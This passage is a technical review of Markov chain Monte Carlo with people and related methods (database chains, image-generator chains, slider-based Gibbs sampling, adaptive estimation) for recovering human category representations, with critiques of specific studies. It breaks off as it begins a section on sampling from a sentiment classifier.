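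Linked chains have since produced clearer signs that a fruit category can include several colours. *Uncovering Childrens' Category Representations with MCMCP* (Leon Villagra, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2022) reports two-peaked colour distributions for apples and grapes among five-year-olds, seven-year-olds and adults. *Charting children's fruit categories with Markov-Chain Monte Carlo with People* (León-Villagrá, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) describes the children's results more fully. The 99 children believed they were teaching a robot to draw fruit, a story the researchers added because children in pilot tests had enjoyed picking blue oranges. Both age groups chose reddish and greenish apples and bluish and greenish grapes, but only orange oranges.

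These chains mixed much better than those of 2010. After burn-in, R̂ averaged 1.12 for the five-year-olds and 1.26 for the seven-year-olds. The younger group's lower value doesn't necessarily mean better data, because chains also converge quickly when participants have no strong preferences. Five-year-olds accepted 41% of proposals, not far below the 50% that pure guessing would produce. The researchers acknowledge that noisier choices could explain why the younger children's categories looked so broad. The seven-year-olds accepted 25%, so their results are harder to attribute to guessing.

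Even the older children's chains don't settle the dispute over prototypes. The researchers looked for peaks in the parameter space, but every chain combined the choices of many children. If half the children thought of apples as red and half as green, the linked chains would visit both colours even though each child had a single prototype. Finding two peaks in one person's category requires long chains from that person, and such chains mixed worst in both fruit experiments with adults.

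## Photographs from databases and image generators

Six numbers described each fruit, and nine described each stick figure. A small colour photograph, 64 pixels high and 64 wide, takes 12,288 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. If an experimenter ran a chain over these numbers and made each proposal by adding random noise to the current picture, nearly every proposal from a photograph of a dog would show the same dog with some grain over it. Some direction leads to a different dog, but in 12,288 dimensions a random step typically moves only about 1/111 of its length along any one direction. Participants would spend the session choosing between two increasingly noisy copies of the same photograph.

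Researchers have got around this either by restricting the chain to existing pictures or by running it over short lists of numbers, which a neural network turns into realistic pictures.

### Chains over a fixed set of items

*Identifying representations of categories of discrete items* (Hsu, Martin and colleagues, 2012) introduced the database version and tried it on faces and landscapes. *Identifying category representations for complex stimuli* (Hsu, Martin and colleagues, 2019) gives the full account and adds an experiment with words. The participant's task is unchanged, but proposals are generated differently because a photograph from the internet has no numerical parameters to adjust.

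The computer first calculates a rough similarity between every pair of items. It then links each item to some similar ones and draws each proposal at random from the items linked to the current one. These proposals are hard to keep symmetric. If an item has b links, each linked item is proposed with probability 1/b, so proposals between two linked items are equally likely in both directions only if the two have the same number of links.

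Linking every item to its nearest neighbour doesn't achieve this. If three photographs lie on a line, with A at 0, B at 1 and C at 3, the nearest neighbour of C is B, but the nearest neighbour of B is A. If the links run only one way, the chain can leave C but never return. If the computer adds the missing return link, B has two neighbours while A and C have one each, and the chain would spend half its trials on B even if the participant had no preference among the three. In general, such a chain samples each item in proportion to its strength multiplied by its number of links, so a photograph that resembles many others would look more typical than the participant thinks it is.

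Hsu and colleagues instead look for the set of links with the greatest total similarity in which every item has exactly b links, a problem called maximum-weight b-matching. Solving it exactly takes too long for large databases, so they used an approximation that leaves small differences in the number of links per item. A photograph with five links instead of six would receive 17% too little weight. A crude similarity measure slows the chain but does not change the distribution it converges to, as long as the links connect all the items. In the face and word experiments, one proposal in ten was a jump to an item drawn at random from the whole set, which helps a chain move between clusters.

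### Happy faces, moral words and seasons

The face experiment used 1,271 small grey portraits of 64 people. Sixty students each made 100 choices in each of four chains, two for happy faces and two for sad ones. Ten students in succession contributed to each chain, for a total of 1,000 choices. The researchers linked each portrait to others and compared using six links per portrait, 16 links, and six links with a random number of steps between the current portrait and the proposal. Six links per portrait did not connect the whole set, so the chains could not reach 55 of the portraits.

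An earlier study by Martin, Griffiths and Sanborn built a continuous space of faces from the same portraits and ran ordinary MCMCP in it. Forty new people rated average faces from both studies on a scale from 1 (very sad) to 9 (very happy). The average faces from the happy database chains scored between 1.2 and 1.6 points higher than those from the continuous space, depending on the type of proposal. For sad faces, one type of proposal produced averages rated 0.4 points sadder than those from the continuous space, another produced averages rated 0.3 points less sad, and the third did not differ significantly.

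Hsu and colleagues conclude that the database method outperformed the older one on happy faces. But a higher rating shows only that the average face was happier, and a chain should visit happy faces in proportion to how typical they are, not converge on the broadest smile. The researchers make this point when they explain why the ratings rose and fell over the trials. The students had also judged which face was happier, which is a question about intensity. The ratings do show that the chains reached the right part of the database.

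For the experiment on words, the researchers took 160 words from a dictionary that sorts moral vocabulary into five "foundations". According to the theory behind the dictionary, conservatives draw on all five, while liberals mainly value avoiding harm and being fair. Each participant chose 400 times between two words, picking the one more relevant to morality. Participants continued only their own chains, so the researchers could compare 131 liberals with 52 conservatives.

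| Foundation | Share of conservatives' choices | Share of liberals' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 15% | 27% |
| Fairness | 19% | 29% |
| In-group loyalty | 10% | 10% |
| Authority | 15% | 13% |
| Purity | 41% | 21% |

The two groups differed significantly, and Hsu and colleagues consider the result consistent with the theory. The shares for loyalty and authority are nearly the same in both groups, so the shares alone support only the part of the theory about purity. But shares have to add up to 100%, so the conservatives' large share for purity lowers their other shares. Ratios between foundations avoid this problem. Conservatives chose authority words as often as harm words, while liberals chose them half as often as harm words. The ratio of loyalty words to harm words is about 0.7 for conservatives and 0.4 for liberals. These ratios fit the theory better, though the paper does not test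 them. Earlier research had not found purity to be dominant among conservatives, and Hsu and colleagues do not explain this result.

There were so few words that participants could also have rated every one in fewer than half as many trials. The database method is more useful when the set is too large for anyone to rate in full, as in the experiment on seasons. That experiment used 4,000 pictures, which were the top results of internet searches for phrases such as "winter season". The computer compared all 7,998,000 pairs by colour and local detail and gave each picture five links, the smallest number that kept the whole set connected. The researchers recruited 90 people online, although the three groups of ten they report account for only 30. Each group produced a chain of 1,000 choices for each season.

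The ten most frequently chosen pictures for each season clearly showed that season. Chains for the same season grew more alike in colour over time and usually resembled each other more than they resembled chains for other seasons, which is reasonable evidence of convergence on colour. But participants can see at most about a quarter of the database in a chain of 1,000 choices, which isn't enough to determine how typical each picture is.

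A chain over a database also counts each item separately, so common kinds of picture get more weight. Suppose participants find snowy fields and bare trees equally good examples of winter, but the database contains 300 snowy fields and 100 bare trees. The chain will spend three quarters of its time on snowy fields. Hsu and colleagues warn about this kind of bias, using the example of a face database in which most of the women are young and most of the men are old. A researcher who used it to compare male and female faces might recover a difference in age.

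### Chains through an image generator

In *Capturing human category representations by sampling in deep feature spaces*, Peterson, Suchow and colleagues (2018) replaced the database with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained together. The first network turns lists of random numbers into pictures, and the second learns to distinguish those pictures from real photographs. The first learns to produce pictures that the second classifies as real. After training, the first network is used as an image generator. Similar lists of numbers usually give similar pictures, and nearly every list gives something that resembles a photograph.

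At each step of the chain, the computer adds noise to the current list z to obtain a proposal z*, the generator turns both lists into pictures, and the participant picks the better example of the category. The proposals are symmetric in z, so by the proof given earlier the chain samples lists in proportion to how typical their pictures are.

The researchers first used an image generator trained on photographs of Asian faces. Fifty people recruited online each made 64 choices in about five minutes, for a total of 3,200. There were four chains for each of the categories male, female, happy and sad, and each participant continued the chains from where the previous one had stopped. Half the proposals were small steps and half were large.

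For comparison, another 50 people made the same number of choices between pairs of unrelated random faces, and the researchers used these choices to calculate classification images. The average happy face from the chains had a full smile, while the one from the classification images barely showed its teeth. Another 30 people strongly preferred the averages from the chains in all four categories. They still preferred them after 50 more people had doubled the number of trials behind the classification images.

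The preference is clear, but part of it may come from how strong the expressions were. A classification image estimates a direction, such as from less happy to happier faces, but the method does not determine how far to move in that direction. Peterson and colleagues observe that all four classification images looked close to an average face. Moving further in the same directions might have produced a clear smile, but they do not report trying this.

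### Objects, and a test on real photographs

The larger study used a generator trained on 1.2 million photographs of all kinds of things, at 64 by 64 pixels. Participants saw five categories of objects (bottle, car, fire hydrant, person and television) or five from nature (bird, body of water, fish, flower and landscape). 650 people made 41,600 choices, about 4,160 per category in four chains. When a proposal left the permitted range, the computer moved it to the opposite side. This keeps proposals symmetric without automatically rejecting any, because the distance between two points on a closed loop is the same in both directions.

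Participants accepted about half of the proposals, a rate that Peterson and colleagues describe as near the common goal. Under the ratio rule, however, a rate that high means each choice must have carried little information, since even someone who picked the stronger of two pictures only 60% of the time would accept 48% of proposals. The choices were probably uninformative because in many pairs neither picture looked anything like a fire hydrant. They did carry some information, since the chains for different categories moved apart. Classification images from the same number of choices separated the categories much less.

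To test whether the samples were useful outside the experiment, the researchers collected about 500 photographs per category from Flickr. A companion network converted each photograph into a list of numbers in the generator's space. One rule then assigned the photograph to the category whose average sample was nearest. The other fitted several bell curves to each category's samples and chose the category with the highest probability at the photograph's position. Only the nearest-average rule could be used with classification images. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

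| Photographs of | Chains, nearest average | Chains, fitted distribution | Classification images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Body of water | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Fish | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Flower | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Landscape | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| **All five** | **0.37** | **0.38** | **0.30** |
| Bottle | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Fire hydrant | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
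| Car | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Person | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Television | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| **All five** | **0.42** | **0.35** | **0.26** |

The chains did better overall in both groups and under both rules, but under the nearest-average rule, which treats the two methods alike, they did better in only five of the ten categories. Classification images outperformed both versions of the chains for fish, bottles and cars.

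Individual rows are also hard to interpret. A rule that labelled every photograph a television would score 1.00 on televisions and zero on everything else, so the 0.77 for people and 0.73 for televisions, next to 0.11 for fire hydrants, may partly reflect the rule giving those two labels too often. The 0.01 for fish means that the rule labelled almost no photographs of fish correctly, but it doesn't show that the participants' idea of a fish was wrong. The generator may produce poor images of fish, the companion network may misplace photographs of fish, or the average of several kinds of fish may lie closer to another category. Peterson and colleagues could have separated these possibilities by applying the nearest-average rule to averages of real, labelled photographs in the same space. This would have shown how well any average could do there, but they report no such baseline.

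Even perfect accuracy would have shown only that the samples put the boundaries between five categories in roughly the right places, and quite different distributions can share the same boundaries. The photographs' labels also came from Flickr, so the test measures the samples' agreement with those labels more than with the participants' own categories.

### What a generator can and can't show

The generator learned what to draw from a dataset, so the choice of dataset can still bias the results, although Peterson and colleagues write that drawing the pictures during the experiment removes this bias. A generator trained only on Asian faces won't produce the full range of faces that a participant might consider happy, however long the chain runs, and the samples contain no sign of what is missing. The researchers do acknowledge that a generator may lack features that matter to people, or contain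 so many irrelevant ones that most trials are wasted.

The generator also affects which pictures appear, much as duplicates do in a database. The chain samples lists of numbers, which the generator turns into pictures. If a tenth of all lists become beaches and a hundredth become mountain lakes, and participants find both equally good examples of a body of water, the samples will include ten times as many beaches. When the lists are spread evenly over the permitted range, as they were in the object study, each kind of picture appears in proportion to its typicality multiplied by how often the generator would draw it at random. An experimenter could estimate that frequency from a few thousand random pictures and divide by it.

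Peterson and colleagues also display several versions of each category, such as different kinds of landscape, as evidence that the chains found more than one peak. They fitted many bell curves to the samples and showed the 40 most interpretable centres out of the 50 with the greatest weight. A fit with many curves always has many centres, even if the category has one broad peak. Chains that have not converged can also produce separate clusters by chance, as the simulations for the fruit experiment showed.

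### Facial expressions, one person at a time

All the generator chains described so far passed through many people. Haijiang Yan and colleagues at the University of Warwick developed a faster version for faces, which they report converged for a single person in fewer than 150 trials (Yan, Chater and Sanborn, 2023, *Exploring human representations of facial affect*). By their account, earlier studies had needed thousands of choices from a succession of people to estimate an average happy or sad face. They used a variational auto-encoder, a network that learns to compress pictures into a few numbers and rebuild them, and concentrated the proposals where this network placed the category.

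*Quickly recovering comprehensive individual mental representations of facial affect*, a later preprint by Yan, Tsvetkov, Chater and Sanborn (2024), calls the network a gatekeeper. In an experiment with 90 people, chains with the gatekeeper converged in about ten minutes, faster than ordinary MCMCP, and produced more representative faces. The preliminary results in *Recovering individual mental representations of facial affect* (Yan, Chater and colleagues, 2024) support a slightly more cautious claim, that most guided chains converged within one session.

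The speed has a cost, which the formulas in *PriorProbe*, the group's 2026 study, make explicit. There the gatekeeper draws each proposed face from its own distribution G, regardless of the current face. Such proposals aren't symmetric, and a participant can't correct for them. If the participant follows the ratio rule for a category with strength P(f), the chain settles on

π(f) ∝ P(f) G(f).

The raw samples therefore describe the person's category multiplied by the network's. Suppose that on some scale of sadness both categories are bell curves with a variance of 1, the person's centred at 0 and the network's at 2. The samples will be centred at 1 with a variance of 1/2. They are narrower than either category, which would make the person look more certain than they are. Part of the gain in speed comes from this narrowing, since a smaller region takes less time to explore.

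Researchers can undo the multiplication by weighting each sample by 1/G. This works poorly where G is small, because a few rare samples then get most of the total weight. Where G is close to zero, weighting doesn't help, because the experiment hardly ever shows those images. This would happen, for example, if someone pictures sadness as a blank stare that the network classifies as neutral.

In *PriorProbe*, 55 people made 1,000 choices each, which took an hour and a half on average. They alternated between choosing from two faces for a named emotion and choosing from two emotions for a given face. A list of 16 numbers described each expression, and both faces in a pair showed the same person, so that participants couldn't choose by identity. The researchers had trained the image generator on videos of 101 people posing six expressions, so a participant could find blends of posed expressions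 but perhaps not a real half-smile.

The researchers wanted to recover each person's prior, meaning how readily that person attributes each of seven emotions before seeing a face. To do this, they weighted the sampled emotions by 1/G. They then tested the priors on 65 real photographs that a recognition network found particularly ambiguous. The network alone correctly predicted people's answers on 24% of trials, compared with 14% for guessing. Multiplying its probabilities by each person's own prior raised the figure to 37% and made 49 of the 55 people easier to predict.

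The check provides little evidence about the recovered faces. A person's prior alone predicts the same emotion for every photograph, the one that person names most readily, yet these priors predicted answers significantly better than the network did. Much of the improvement could therefore come from knowing that one person tends to answer "neutral" and another "sad". Those tendencies are real information about individuals, but testing the recovered faces would require checking whether they predict which photographs a person calls sad. The researchers also describe 65 photographs as too few for firm conclusions.

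### When several people share a chain

Most studies with photographs have avoided long sessions by passing chains from person to person, but the people sharing a chain may have different categories. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* (Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov, 2022) cites a growing body of research in which judgements of traits such as trustworthiness reflect individual differences more than any shared view. When categories differ, what a shared chain recovers depends on how long each person's turn lasts. The following derivation is not from any of the studies above.

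Suppose one person's category is a bell curve with its centre at −2 and another's has its centre at 2, both with a variance of 1. They alternate, one choice each, and the steps are small. As before, the probability of accepting a small step is about 1/2 + Λ/4, where Λ is the log ratio of the proposal's strength to the current stimulus's. Averaged over the two people, this is 1/2 + (Λ₁ + Λ₂)/8, which is how a single person would choose if their log ratio were the average of the two. The chain therefore samples from a distribution proportional to √(f₁f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the two categories. Its logarithm is, apart from a constant,

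−(x + 2)²/4 − (x − 2)²/4 = −x²/2 − 2.

This is a bell curve centred at 0 with a variance of 1, and neither person has such a category. The chain visits the stimulus at 0 most often, although both people consider it only 14% as typical as their own best example. The disagreement between them does not affect the spread of the samples.

If each person instead makes thousands of choices before passing the chain on, the chain settles on one person's category and then on the other's. The pooled samples are an equal mixture of the two categories, with peaks near −2 and 2 and a variance of 5. Turns of intermediate length give results in between. When steps have a standard deviation of 0.5, the chain covers about 63% of the remaining distance to the centre of the current person's category every 16 choices.

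| Choices per turn | Centre of the chain at the end of a turn | Variance of all samples | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 from the middle | 1.0 | one |
| 16 | 0.9 | 1.3 | one |
| 44 | 1.8 | 2.4 | one |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.7 | two |
| Thousands | 2.0 | close to 5 | two |

Real studies fall at various points in this table. In the face study by Peterson and colleagues, each person made only about four choices per chain if everyone worked on all 16 chains, and in the object study each made about three. The fruit chains of León-Villagrá and colleagues passed to a new person after about 44 choices, and the happy and sad chains of Hsu and colleagues after 100. But the table assumes a single dimension. Chains through fruit or faces take longer to reach a person's own category, so all these studies are closer to the top of the table than their turn lengths suggest. This makes it more likely that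 the single peak for grape shapes in the linked fruit chains was a compromise between people who disagreed.

Mixing in large jumps does not bring the two peaks back. When the screen shows 0 and 2, the person centred at 2 picks 2 on 88% of trials and the other person almost never does, so together they pick 2 on 44% of trials. They pick 0, the compromise, on the other 56%.

The outcome depends on how steeply typicality falls from each person's best example. If it falls exponentially, as many exemplar models assume for similarity, the shared category is flat between −2 and 2. If each person likes one colour of apple and finds all others equally poor, both colours remain peaks even with very short turns. Disagreement can therefore produce two peaks, as it may have in the children's apple chains, but people may also disagree when there is only one peak.

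Pooling people's choices is less likely to distort the average of a category than its shape. In the example, the pooled centre is 0 however long the turns are, which is a fair summary of the two people. It stops being fair if one of them chooses more decisively, because that person's log ratios are larger and pull the chain towards their own category. Pooling does the least damage to results like the average faces that raters preferred in the study by Peterson and colleagues, while claims that a category has several versions are more at risk.

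An experimenter who has recorded where each participant's turn began could check whether participants disagree about the category. If they share it, a new participant will accept the stimulus left by the previous person about as often as those they see later in the turn. If their categories differ, the chain will move away from that stimulus just after each new turn begins, in a direction that is consistent for each person but differs between people.

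## Facial expressions and colours, a comparison with other ways of asking

The fruit and face studies needed either hours of one person's time or many people in turn, mainly because an experimenter learns so little from a binary choice. A choice yields at most one bit, and only if the experimenter considers both answers equally likely beforehand and the participant makes no errors. If the participant instead picks the stronger stimulus on 80% of trials, the choice yields 0.28 bits about which one is stronger, and at 60% it yields 0.03.

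A chain does not even use all of this, because it discards rejected proposals. At an acceptance rate of 25%, a thousand choices add only about 250 new stimuli to the sample. Researchers can get more from each trial by showing better stimuli or by asking for a more detailed response.

### Happy and sad faces

*Testing the efficiency of Markov chain Monte Carlo with people using facial affect categories* (Martin, Griffiths and Sanborn, 2012) examined the choice of stimuli by comparing MCMCP with reverse correlation, the family of methods that includes classification images. Reverse correlation also usually offers two options per question, so each response has the same limit of one bit. But its stimuli are random throughout, whereas those in a chain depend on earlier answers.

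The two categories were happy and sad faces, in the continuous space that the database study later used for comparison. According to Hsu and colleagues, the researchers built this space from eigenfaces, which are patterns of light and dark. Adding different amounts of several eigenfaces to the average face produces different faces, so a list of amounts describes each face and a chain can run over these lists. The researchers averaged the faces in each chain, and these averages came to represent the two emotions in fewer trials than reverse correlation took.

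As with the stick-figure animals, random stimuli seldom belong to the category, while a chain for happy faces soon produces mostly happy faces. However, an average face only gives evidence about the centre of a category, so the comparison does not show how well either method measures the spread.

### A slider instead of a choice

Harrison and colleagues changed how participants respond in a method called Gibbs sampling with people (GSP). The participant sees one stimulus and moves a slider that controls one of its dimensions, such as the hue of a colour, until the stimulus fits the category as well as possible. The computer keeps the result, and the next slider controls another dimension.

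The method relies on an assumption about how people set the slider. Let f(i) be the strength of the stimulus at position i, with the other dimensions fixed. The probability of stopping at i has to be

P(choose i) = f(i)^γ / Σ f(j)^γ,

where the sum covers every position j. With only two positions, this is the ratio rule with a choice exponent. If γ = 1 and f is the category distribution, each response is a draw from the conditional distribution, which gives the probability of each value of one dimension given the values of the others.

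Such draws leave the category distribution unchanged. If the current stimulus is a sample from that distribution, the next one is too, because the fixed dimensions already have the right distribution and the participant draws the remaining one from its distribution in the category given the others. The computer makes no proposals, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a proposal width.

If the stimuli A, B and C from the earlier example, with strengths 1, 3 and 6, were positions on a slider, a single response would select them with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. A chain of binary choices starting from A had still not quite reached these probabilities after three trials. A slider response can also carry more information. If the experimenter considers 100 positions equally likely and the participant's answers fall evenly over ten of them, each response yields 3.3 bits, as much as a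 dozen choices by someone who is right 80% of the time.

Harrison and colleagues derive the formula from independent Gumbel errors, as with the ratio rule, but they must also assume that the participant considers every position on the slider. Someone who starts at a good red apple may stop there and never discover the green ones at the other end. The researchers expect this to do little harm, because people tend to concentrate on the promising part of a slider and can guess what lies between the positions they try. An experimenter can also require participants to move the slider before accepting an answer.

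The shape of the errors matters more for a slider than it did for pairs. γ doesn't depend on the number of options if the errors are Gumbel, but it does if they are independent and Gaussian. With Gaussian errors, γ is 2.2 times as high for 100 positions of nearly equal strength as for two, according to a calculation that is not in the paper. A bell-shaped category could then look up to a third narrower on a slider than in binary choices by the same person. Neighbouring positions probably share some error, so the real difference could be larger or smaller.

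### Averaging several answers

Harrison and colleagues also tried collecting several responses to the same slider and passing on their average. For a bell-shaped category, the average of n responses has 1/n of the variance of a single response, which has the same effect as multiplying γ by n. With ten responses, the chain samples a distribution proportional to f^(10γ), whose standard deviation is 32% of the value for single responses. The researchers intended this narrowing because they usually wanted highly typical stimuli. Averaging moves the procedure from sampling towards optimisation, the search for the single best stimulus.

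The average can be a bad choice when a category has two peaks. Suppose each person is equally likely to set an apple's colour to red or to green. In 89% of groups of ten, between three and seven people choose red, so the average is a muddy colour between the two. The researchers instead smooth the ten responses into a curve and take its highest point, which in this example is the more popular colour. This avoids the muddy colours but exaggerates majorities. If each person picks red with probability 0.6 and green with probability 0.4, green is chosen for only about 27% of groups, when ties are broken at random.

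### Eight colour words

The direct comparison between sliders and binary choices used the colours of eight words: chocolate, cloud, eggshell, grass, lavender, lemon, strawberry and sunset. Each colour had a hue from 0 to 360, and a saturation and a lightness from 0 to 100. Fifty-seven people made binary choices, 53 used single sliders, and 312 used sliders whose responses the computer averaged in groups of ten. Each method had five chains per word, and every chain passed to a new person at each of its 30 steps.

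Another 322 people rated, from 1 to 4, how well the resulting colours matched the words. Slider chains reached high ratings faster than binary chains and levelled off higher, and averaging raised the ratings further. Harrison and colleagues then checked several other explanations for the gap.

| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slider responses take longer | Compared ratings at equal total time | Single sliders still clearly ahead |
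| Wrong proposal width | Five widths, from 10 to 50 units; 153 people | Little difference in quality |
| Wording of the question | Three wordings for each method; 190 people | No systematic effect visible |
| Each choice is noisy | Ten choices per step; 302 people | Small improvement |
| Single samples are noisy | Averaged all samples after the sixth step | Binary choices still wrong for chocolate, eggshell and lavender |

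These checks make it unlikely that a badly chosen setting explains the result. But they all limited chains to 30 steps, whereas Sanborn and colleagues ran chains of several hundred choices. With the main proposal width of 30 units, even a participant who made no errors and judged only by hue would move a chain by 12 degrees per trial on average. A chain that started on the opposite side of the colour wheel would need about 15 trials to reach the right hue, while a participant using a slider could get there in one response. The proposals also had the same width on all three dimensions, although the hue scale is 3.6 times as long as the other two, so the tests of five widths don't show whether larger steps in hue alone would have helped.

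The ratings are also flawed because they reward typical colours rather than a correct spread. If a category is bell-shaped in three dimensions, perfect samples from it are on average 35% as typical as the best example. Raising the distribution to the tenth power narrows it, and samples from it then average 87%. Raters would therefore prefer the second set, even though its spread is far too narrow for the category.

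Harrison and colleagues recognised this and had people rate 4,000 random colours to estimate how suitable each hue was for each word. They plotted the results for grass, lavender, lemon and strawberry. The binary chains had peaks in the wrong places, such as red for grass and blue for lemon, so their low ratings didn't come only from exploring a wide category. These misplaced peaks are better evidence against the binary samples than the ratings are, but unfinished chains would also produce them, particularly when the researchers discarded only the first six steps. The experiment shows that slider chains reach the right colours much sooner, but not which method describes a category better once both have converged.

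### Other domains and longer runs

Harrison and colleagues used sliders in three more domains but did not compare them with binary choices. For emotion in speech, 110 people adjusted seven properties of recorded sentences, such as pitch and duration. Ratings of the target emotion improved during the first pass through the sliders and then levelled off, about 0.9 points above the ratings of the other emotions on a four-point scale. One pass was also enough for faces from an image generator with ten dimensions, where they averaged five responses at each step.

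Musical chords are a better test of whether sliders can recover several peaks. In the chord study, 134 people adjusted the two intervals of a three-note chord to make it as pleasant as possible, and the computer did not average their responses. The samples had peaks at the intervals of the Western tuning system and at familiar chords such as the major triad. The chains could have missed these peaks if people had always stopped at the first acceptable chord. However, many people shared each chain, so the samples don't show that any one person had all the peaks.

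The slider's long-run speed advantage depends on the category. If the category's dimensions are independent, one pass through d sliders gives an independent sample. For a bell-shaped category with many dimensions, the best Metropolis chain needs about 3d steps per independent sample, according to a standard result. A Barker chain works at 0.72 times that speed, so it needs about 4.2d choices. An ideal slider response is therefore worth about four well-tuned binary choices, but the advantage shrinks if each slider response takes two or three times as long as a binary choice. Real binary chains do worse. For six-dimensional fruit, the formula gives 25 recorded samples per independent one, but the chains of León-Villagrá and colleagues needed about a hundred.

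Sliders lose their advantage when the dimensions depend on each other. In the earlier experiment with golden rectangles, for example, only a narrow range of widths is right for a given height, and only a narrow range of heights for a given width. The chain reaches a golden rectangle almost immediately and then stays near its size. For a bell-shaped category in two dimensions with a correlation of 0.95, a thousand passes would be equivalent to only about 51 independent samples. Sliders for size and proportion would solve the problem, but the experimenter would have to know beforehand that these were the right axes.

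*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* combines the two methods by changing one dimension in each proposal and having the chooser make a binary choice. The paper argues that this brings efficiency in large spaces closer to that of sliders. For an ideal chooser this is doubtful, because changing one dimension at a time allows larger steps but takes d trials to try all d dimensions, which offsets the gain. The method could still be more efficient if differences along a single dimension are easier to judge, which Harrison and colleagues consider plausible for people.

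### When there is nothing to slide

A slider requires the computer to vary the stimulus smoothly along some dimension and show each intermediate stimulus quickly. Words about morality and photographs of winter have no such dimension. Hsu and colleagues could use binary choices for both because participants only had to compare two existing items. They also argue that asking which face is a better example of happiness is better defined than asking how good an example one face is.

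Participants in a binary task also don't have to produce anything. In serial reproduction, another method that passes stimuli from person to person, each participant imitates a stimulus, and the imitation becomes the next participant's stimulus. Harrison and colleagues note that this works only for stimuli people can reproduce whole, such as a spoken sentence. Someone who can recognise a sad face but can't draw one can still choose between two faces in a binary task.

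In iterated learning, the participant guesses what lies behind a stimulus, such as the emotion behind a face, instead of imitating it. The computer then generates the next stimulus from that guess. Unlike with binary choices or sliders, the experimenter has to specify how the computer does this, and *PriorProbe* warns that the recovered beliefs can be biased if this rule differs from the participant's own categories.

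### Choosing the next question by calculation

Adaptive methods keep the simple response but calculate which stimulus to show next. *Bayesian adaptive estimation of high-dimensional psychometric functions* proposes a method for estimating a psychometric function, which gives the probability of one of two responses at each stimulus. After each answer, the method updates its estimate in about a second and selects the stimulus expected to provide the most information. According to the paper, GSP can't estimate such functions in tasks with binary responses, and the older adaptive method QUEST+ does not scale well beyond four dimensions. The paper's evidence for its method comes from simulations.

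This efficiency doesn't help if the function isn't what needs estimating. The method assumes a logistic curve, with an allowance for lapses of attention. If the two responses are category labels, it finds the boundary between the categories faster, but the labels still don't determine the centre of either category. An adaptive method could instead estimate p(x|c) from choices between two stimuli, using information from rejected stimuli as well as chosen ones. It would then need a model of the category's possible shapes, and a model that allowed only one peak could not recover separate peaks for red and green apples. Hsu and colleagues expect binary chains to do better on real-world material because the chains require fewer assumptions about how people decide, but they had not compared the two approaches directly.

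Other methods search only for the best stimulus. Human-in-the-loop optimisation, the subject of *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), uses people's responses to improve a design step by step. In one version, preferential Bayesian optimisation, the computer fits a model of how much people like each possible stimulus and uses it to choose which stimuli to compare next. This method shows mediocre members of the category only when they help it find better ones, so the stimuli it shows are not a sample of the category.

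Averaged sliders or an optimiser are the better choice for a researcher who wants one convincing strawberry colour or one very sad voice, and ratings by new people are a suitable check. To measure how widely a category varies, or whether it has two peaks, the researcher should use single slider responses if the stimuli have sensible axes, and long binary chains if they don't. The slider samples would still have an unknown exponent, like binary samples. Teaching participants a category with two peaks would allow a fairer comparison of the two methods than colour words did.

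## A sentiment classifier in place of the person

Researchers can't see how strong a stimulus is in a person's mind, so binary choices and sliders both rely on an assumption, such as the ratio rule, about how strength turns into a response. With a classifier, a program that assigns inputs to categories, researchers don't need that assumption because the program outputs its probabilities as numbers. *Artificial mental phenomena* (Liang and Acuna, 2019) used these probabilities to study which inputs a sentiment classifier treats as positive. It is an early demonstration on a single small network. The method still needs an assumption about how common each possible input is, and that assumption can determine most of the result.

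### From a boundary to a distribution

The first half of their paper concerns boundaries. It uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that words found in similar contexts get similar lists. Liang and Acuna mixed the embeddings of a female and a male word, such as "woman" and "man", and added an occupation. A scoring rule then answered "female" or "male", and they recorded the share of the male word at which the answer switched. By their rule, this share is

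α = 1/2 + (w_f − w_m) / 2(1 − k),

where k is the similarity between the two gender words, and w_f and w_m are the occupation's similarities to the female and the male word. If k is 0.7 and "electrician" is 0.1 closer to "man" than to "woman", the answer switches to "male" when only a third of the mixture is male. The switching points correlated modestly (about 0.37) with the share of men in each occupation in US labour statistics. An earlier method had reached 0.9.

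A switching point doesn't show what a typical input looks like, so Liang and Acuna also wanted to start from the response and find the inputs that produce it. They cite Sanborn and colleagues' experiments as the precedent. For this second study, they used 25,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative, to compute an embedding of 100 numbers for each word. They averaged the embeddings of all the words in a review to get one list, s, for the whole review. Then they trained a small neural network to turn s into p(positive | s), the probability that the review is positive. In cross-validation its AUC was 0.953, meaning that a random positive review gets a higher probability than a random negative one 95.3% of the time.

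### A sampler that follows the slope

Liang and Acuna used the No-U-Turn sampler to draw embeddings that the network treats as positive. *The No-U-Turn Sampler* (Hoffman and Gelman, 2011) describes it as a way to avoid the slow random wandering of ordinary chains. The sampler treats the current sample as a ball on a frictionless surface that is low where the target probability is high. It pushes the ball in a random direction and calculates its path in small steps, using the slope of the surface to update its speed. It extends the path forwards or backwards in time, doubling the length with each extension, until the ball begins to turn back towards where it started. It then picks one of the points on the path as the next sample, in a way that preserves detailed balance.

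Such a path can cross much of the distribution and still end at a probable point. Hoffman and Gelman estimate that the computation needed for an independent sample grows roughly as D^(5/4) for D dimensions, compared with D² for a Metropolis chain that takes random steps. With 100 dimensions and equal constants, the sampler would need about 1/32 of the computation.

A person couldn't take part in this procedure, because every step requires the exact rate at which the log probability changes along each of the 100 dimensions. Software can calculate these rates for a neural network. Liang and Acuna discarded the first 10,000 samples, during which the sampler usually also adjusts its step length, and kept the next 10,000.

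The network judges one embedding at a time, and the computer carries out the rest of the sampling procedure. Zhu and colleagues later had GPT-4 choose between two stimuli instead, and relied on the Barker rule. The classifier's probabilities are available directly, so there is no choice exponent to account for, and the classifier has no fatigue or memory of earlier trials. But p(positive | s) is the probability that s is labelled positive, and labels alone do not determine the centre of a category.

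### The prior that Bayes' rule requires

Bayes' rule converts the classifier's output into a distribution over inputs:
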